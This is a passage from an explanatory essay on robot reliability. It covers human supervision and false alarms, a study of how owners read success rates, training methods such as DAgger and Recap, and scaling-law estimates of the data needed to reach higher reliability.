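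A robotaxi's outside cameras record a public street, while a home robot's cameras may record someone in the bath. 1X said that owners would have to approve remote sessions, and that they could mark rooms as off limits and have software blur people. These are sensible precautions, and there is a precedent for the worry. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that workers who labelled images from test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum had posted some of them online, including one of a woman on the toilet. (The maker, iRobot, said that the people in the test homes had agreed to the recording.)

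The precautions can conflict with safety. An operator who sees only a blur can't tell whether someone is in pain, and a person who has fallen may be unable to approve the call. A family that buys a robot for an elderly relative would have to decide beforehand when an operator may connect without the relative's permission.

### People who watch machines that rarely fail

Having someone watch a robot all the time works badly as an alternative to alarms. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. People also lose skills they don't use, so an operator who takes over only when the machine can't cope has to handle the hardest cases with little practice. Bainbridge concluded that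 the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was at the wheel to take over if necessary. US accident investigators at the NTSB found that the driver had been looking at a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. They named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the loss of attention that automation causes. Before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

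The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change disrupted its prediction of where she was going. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before hitting her. A monitor that checked for inconsistent predictions might have warned the driver several seconds earlier, possibly in time to brake.

The more reliable a robot is, the harder it is for the person watching it to stay alert and in practice. Someone watching one robot that needs help every 100 hours would see a failure about once every two and a half working weeks. An operator answering calls from 600 such robots would get about six an hour, which is frequent enough to avoid this problem. But the operator would miss any failure that a robot didn't report.

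As robots improve, a larger share of their alarms are also false. Suppose a monitor catches 96% of failures and flags 2.5% of successes. If the robot fails in one run in ten, about four alarms in five are real. If it fails in one run in 1,000, only about one alarm in 27 is real. An operator who has dismissed 26 false alarms may well dismiss the real one too. Airports face a similar problem with X-ray screening, and some keep staff attentive by inserting images of weapons that aren't in the bags. A robot maker could send its operators recorded failures in the same way.

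### How owners read a success rate

In many homes the only supervisor will be the owner, who has to decide whether to stay in the room. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how people without robotics training make such judgements in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*. They recruited 112 people online and excluded 11. They gave each participant 16 tasks to read about, such as moving a bottle of tea to the fridge, with different combinations of success rates and descriptions of likely failures. The participant then watched a video of one run. The researchers chose videos of successes and failures in proportion to the robot's real success rate.

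Participants generally trusted the robot more to do the task alone, and felt more comfortable about having it do the task at home, when its stated success rate was higher. When they saw what they believed to be the robot's own estimate of that rate, they predicted the outcome correctly 61.9% of the time, which was better than without the estimate. But the robots succeeded at about 66% of the tasks on average, so predicting success every time would have been slightly more accurate. This comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because the researchers inferred the predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral rating as a prediction of failure.

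When participants rated their confidence that the robot would succeed at the top of a five-point scale, its stated success rate averaged about 76%. The average may be this low partly because few of the robots did much better and because the top rating needn't mean certainty. But one participant wrote that anything below 70% "felt iffy", which suggests a threshold far too low for a robot that carries glass or a person.

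The stated estimates were also more accurate than a real robot's would be, because Sheidlower and colleagues presented actual test results as the robot's predictions. In an unfamiliar home, the robot would have to estimate its success rate in conditions nobody had tested, and a wrong estimate could mislead even an owner who understood it correctly.

Most participants also wanted to know how the robot might fail, and 71% of those online found descriptions of past failures on similar tasks useful. In a smaller study, 14 people who watched a real arm put soup cans on a shelf had more concrete worries. One asked whether a failure would damage anything or anyone, and another worried about a can landing on a ceramic tile floor. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend that developers routinely publish both the most common failures and the worst ones. Owners can use that information to decide whether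 to stay in the room. They can leave a robot alone if it usually fails by leaving a can on the table, but someone needs to keep a toddler away if it sometimes drops cans.

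## Learning from failures and the pace of improvement

Developers can also train a robot's next version on records of its failures. When a person takes over from a robot or marks a chore as failed, the log already holds the camera images, joint positions and commands from the moments before. Over 100 evenings, the table-clearing robot failed or needed help on 20, and fumbled something but recovered on another 30.

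A recording of a failure doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. Either a person has to supply the right movement, or the developer has to work out which of the robot's movements caused the failure. Some current systems use both methods.

### Corrections from an expert

In 2010 Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which trains a policy on corrections. It works in rounds:

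1. An expert performs the task, and a computer records each situation together with the expert's action.
2. The developer trains a policy on these recordings.
3. The policy performs the task, and the computer records the situations it reaches, including the bad ones.
4. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of those situations.
5. The developer adds these new examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
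6. The developer repeats steps 3 to 5, then keeps the policy that does best in a separate test.

DAgger counters the drift of pure imitation by collecting new examples from the situations that the policy's own small errors lead to. This collection has to be repeated because each new policy reaches slightly different situations.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. Training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce the falls, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell after 15. In a Super Mario game, a program trained only by imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from further away. DAgger fixed this by adding the expert's actions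 for those positions to the training data.

Step 4 is awkward with a physical robot because a person watching a recording of a tilted plate can't easily say how fast each joint should have moved. Many developers instead have an operator watch the robot and take over by teleoperation when it goes wrong, then train the robot on the operator's movements. The operator has to notice the error in time, and even experts' corrections vary in quality.

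Corrections also work best when a mistake is recoverable. An expert can level a tilted plate but can't repair a broken one. If a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, DAgger's mathematical guarantee may be no better than that of pure imitation. For a robot that lifts people, the useful corrections would come from the seconds before a drop, and operators would have to collect them with a dummy.

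### Practice with espresso, laundry and boxes

Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that learned from demonstrations, corrections and its own attempts. Learning from its own attempts is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries a task and training favours the actions that led to success. This is difficult because a mistake may cause a failure much later. For example, a robot may fail to fit the coffee basket into an espresso machine because it picked the basket up at the wrong angle.

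The company's method, Recap, trains a second network to estimate how close the robot is to finishing the task. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the network learns from these labels. A movement counts as good if the estimate improves enough afterwards, and otherwise as bad. Human corrections always count as good. The developers then retrain the policy on all the recordings, with "good" or "bad" as an extra input. When the robot is in use, they set this input to "good" so that the policy produces movements like the ones that helped.

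Amin (2026), the conference paper on Recap, reports that on some of the hardest tasks it more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the hardest laundry, which the company measured with button-up shirts. (The company's own post claims that the success rate for espresso more than doubled. With a final rate above 90%, that would mean at least a fivefold cut in failures, so the paper's figure is the safer one.)

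The company also ran the robots for long stretches. They folded the 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., and assembled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory. These runs had no interruptions, but they may still have had failures. Even if all 59 boxes had been perfect, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the rule of three.

The amount of practice was modest. For T-shirts and shorts, the company used two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, without corrections. The first round brought the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robots faster. In another test, the company laid out a T-shirt in a way that often made the earlier policy fold it wrongly, for example with the collar face down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time.

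Halving the failure rate adds about 0.3 nines of reliability. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time needs between six and seven halvings to reach 99.9%, and each is likely to take more practice than the last because there are fewer failures to learn from. The robot fails about 60 times in 600 attempts at 90%, but would need 60,000 attempts to fail as often at 99.9%. At ten minutes per attempt, those 60,000 attempts would take one robot more than a year of non-stop work but 100 robots about four days, so a maker with many robots in use has a large advantage.

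The labels also have to become more accurate as the success rate rises. If the person judging the attempts marks 1% of successes as failures, the errors hardly matter at a 90% success rate. But in 60,000 attempts at 99.9%, that person would mislabel about 600 successes, ten times the number of real failures.

### Faster practice and customers' robots

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a quicker method for short, delicate stages of a task, such as lining up a tiny screw. The large model stays fixed, and a small network learns to adjust the large model's proposed movements. The robot learned to plug in an Ethernet cable from 15 minutes of practice data, collected over two hours. Its median attempt then took less than half as long as that of a person teleoperating the robot.

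The method in *RL Token* (2026) made the most precise stages of four tasks up to three times faster. The company's main measure, successes per ten minutes, combines speed with reliability, so it can't be converted into nines of reliability. According to the paper, a person still has to label every attempt. *BEE* (2026) builds on the method and examines how human corrections should guide it.

Some of Physical Intelligence's models already run on customers' robots, and in February the company published accounts from these customers (Physical Intelligence, 2026). Weave, which folds laundry at a San Francisco laundromat, says that including its own data in the model's pretraining cut interventions per load by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. Ultra, which packs online orders, reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about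 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Ultra uses these interventions to train the next model and sees "no signs of slowing down" after three generations of models. Both firms sell robots that depend on the models, so these are not independent tests.

Physical Intelligence released another model, π0.7, in April 2026 and calls it a "step-change in generalization". Generalization here refers to the range of things the model can do, which can grow without the model becoming more reliable at any one task.

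### What broader data and simulation leave out

Developers can also reduce failures before robots reach customers. Pretraining on recordings of people's everyday activity raised Figure's success rate in unseen homes from 9% to 56%. The variety of the data matters more than its amount. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers collected demonstrations in 32 places, with a different object in each. The resulting policies succeeded 85% to 92.5% of the time in eight unfamiliar places, on tasks such as folding towels and pouring water. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped improving the results.

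Training on broad data still leaves gaps in what robots can do. Physical Intelligence's large models could reliably pick up a screwdriver but struggled to align it with the screw, so the company developed the quicker method. Recordings of daily life also contain few of the rare events that cause serious failures, such as an elderly man's knees giving way halfway out of a chair.

Simulation can supply many such events. In *domain randomisation*, engineers randomly vary the friction, weights, lighting and camera positions from run to run, so that a policy has to cope with all of them. They hope the real room will then be just one more variation. The robot can drop a simulated patient thousands of times without hurting anyone, and extra practice takes computing instead of human time. But Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, point out that policies trained in simulation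 often struggle with real, unpredictable conditions. Engineers can vary only what they think of, and contact between soft things, such as a nightdress and a sling, is hard to simulate. Varying the lighting doesn't make up for getting the friction between them wrong.

### Updates that break something else

A neural network uses the same set of numbers for everything it does. If training adjusts them to stop a robot from gripping wine glasses too hard, the robot may also pick up mugs a little differently. Most of these changes are harmless, but a grip that was only just firm enough can become too loose. In Physical Intelligence's box-assembly test, the first round of practice raised the success rate but lowered the number of boxes per hour. The robot's output doubled only after the second round. Conventional software has the same problem, as when a Waymo release led some cars to pass stopped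 school buses.

Developers have several ways to limit the loss of existing abilities when they retrain a system. DAgger keeps all the old examples in the training data. Recap starts each round from the original pretrained model instead of the latest version, so that unwanted changes don't build up. A quicker method leaves the large model unchanged and keeps a small network's movements close to those the large model proposes. None of these methods guarantees that the new version can still do everything the old one did.

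So the maker has to test again. It can keep a list of past failures and try each one on every new version, but with 200 past failures and 300 trials of each, every update would need 60,000 trials. Even if all of them succeeded, they would show only that each old failure now happens less than about 1% of the time. The maker could run most of these trials in simulation, or release the update to a few robots first, which limits how many people a new fault affects but still puts the first customers at risk.

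### How much data another nine takes

A simple model shows why progress may slow down. Suppose the failure rate *f* falls as a power of the amount of data *N*:

*f* = *A* / *N*^*α*,

where *A* and *α* are constants. To cut failures tenfold, the developer has to multiply the data by 10^(1/*α*). With *α* at 0.5, that is 10², or 100.

If the failure rate falls with the square root of the number of demonstrations (an exponent of 0.5, assumed here for illustration), cutting failures tenfold takes 100 times as many demonstrations. If 1,000 demonstrations give a 90% success rate, reaching 99% would take 100,000, 99.9% would take 10 million and 99.99% would take a billion. At one minute each, 10 million demonstrations would keep one robot busy day and night for 19 years, or 1,000 robots for a week.

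Researchers have measured exponents at much lower levels of reliability. Sartor and Thompson collected results from published papers and found an average exponent of 0.276 across 131 series of tests with different amounts of data. The average was 0.389 for tasks the robots had trained on and 0.155 for unfamiliar ones. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robots to put a peg in a hole. The exponent was 0.72 with 10 mm of clearance and 0.19 with 4 mm. The last column of the table is an extrapolation from these exponents.

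| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Data needed for each further nine |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 0.5 | 100 times as much |
| Published tests, average | 0.276 | 4,200 times |
| Published tests, familiar tasks | 0.389 | 370 times |
| Published tests, unfamiliar tasks | 0.155 | 2.8 million times |
| Peg with 10 mm of clearance | 0.72 | 25 times |
| Peg with 4 mm of clearance | 0.19 | 180,000 times |

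The larger numbers are too uncertain to plan around. In the typical series that Sartor and Thompson examined, the largest data set was only ten times the smallest, and the best success rates averaged 67%. They also left out series in which the fitted exponent was not between 0 and 1, such as those in which more data did not help. The estimate for unfamiliar tasks comes from just 27 series. Xu and colleagues analysed success rates of 30% to 90%, so their results don't show what happens near 99.9% either. Even if a curve fits well between 50% and 90%, improvement above 90% could be faster or slower than the curve predicts.

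The type of data also matters. Sartor and Thompson's median exponent implies that halving the failure rate takes about 24 times as much data. Recap roughly halved the failure rate on some tasks with hundreds of practice attempts per round, probably because those attempts contained the robot's own mistakes. Better hardware can also help. Xu and colleagues found that adding a wrist camera let the robot reach a precision that more demonstrations alone could not.

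The estimates for increasing the variety of training settings are less discouraging. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* predicts that a robot would need training data from 1,191 combinations of place and object to score 0.99 at putting a computer mouse on its pad in new places, up from 32 for a score of about 0.93. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.5. However, the score gives partial credit, and the researchers did not test the prediction.

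### Brooks, Karpathy and the case for faster progress

Brooks's rule of thumb allows at least ten years to reach 99.9% reliability and ten more for each further nine. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work on driver assistance for five years, described a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his view, a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and each further nine takes about as much work. He thought his team had got through two or three nines in those five years.

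Others expect much faster progress. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence argue that more varied data and larger models will produce robust general-purpose robots, as they produced general-purpose models for language and images. They make this case in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast page from Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. Their best argument against Brooks is that a general model doesn't have to learn each new task from scratch. If it has already learned how cloth and cables behave, the next chore may need only weeks of improvement.

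Robotaxis have the longest record. Karpathy recalled a faultless demonstration ride in one of Google's cars around 2014, years before the public could use them. In the company's first report to California's regulator, which covered the period to November 2015, safety drivers took over about once every 1,200 miles. By 2020, they did so about once every 30,000 miles. That is an improvement of 1.4 nines in five years, or one nine about every three and a half years. The comparison is rough, because companies decide which takeovers to report and the cars' routes changed. The improvement was still much faster than one nine a decade, and somewhat slower than Karpathy's estimate for Tesla.

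Brooks's rule is harder to test, because the result depends on which demonstration counts as the start. His slides list waves of self-driving cars beginning in 1987, 1997, 2007 and 2010. Counting from 2007, the rule gives 99.9% reliability in 2017 at the earliest, which fits well with Waymo opening its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The later nines fit less well, at least for safety. At Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about one in 300,000 five-mile trips would end in an injury crash, which is more than five nines. But Brooks means the share of the time that a machine does its job, so a car stuck at a dark traffic light counts as a failure even if nobody is injured.

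The power law is one way to reconcile the forecasts. With an exponent of 0.5, each nine takes 100 times as much data. If a maker's useful data grow by 58% a year, each nine takes ten years, as Brooks expects. If they grow tenfold a year, each takes two. Karpathy's constant amount of work per nine is possible if the work needed to collect each unit of data falls as fast as the amount of data needed grows, for example because customers' robots collect data while working. Robotaxis could collect data this way because a safety driver or a cautious design kept most failures from hurting anyone. A lifting robot can't collect data on failures from its customers in the same way.

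Robots' performance in 2025 and 2026 supports the optimists' view of the early stages. Physical Intelligence announced its first general-purpose policy in October 2024, and a little over a year later that policy's successor was making espresso with a success rate above 90%. In his September 2025 slides, Brooks still listed hands with a tenth of human dexterity among the capabilities "coming along".

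Later nines of reliability have come more slowly where the record is long enough to check. In 2010, a robot at Berkeley folded all 50 towels it was given, taking about 25 minutes per towel. Fifteen years later, DYNA's robots were folding napkins and towels for paying customers with success rates of about 99%. The robots had become far faster and cheaper, but they were still short of 99.9%, which under Brooks's rule could be reached after ten years at the earliest. DYNA's robots use newer methods than the Berkeley robot did, so their progress over the next few years will better test whether larger models have changed the pace. If they reach 99.9% on the same towels by 2028, Brooks's timetable will look too slow for repetitive work, although reliability in unfamiliar homes would still need a separate test.
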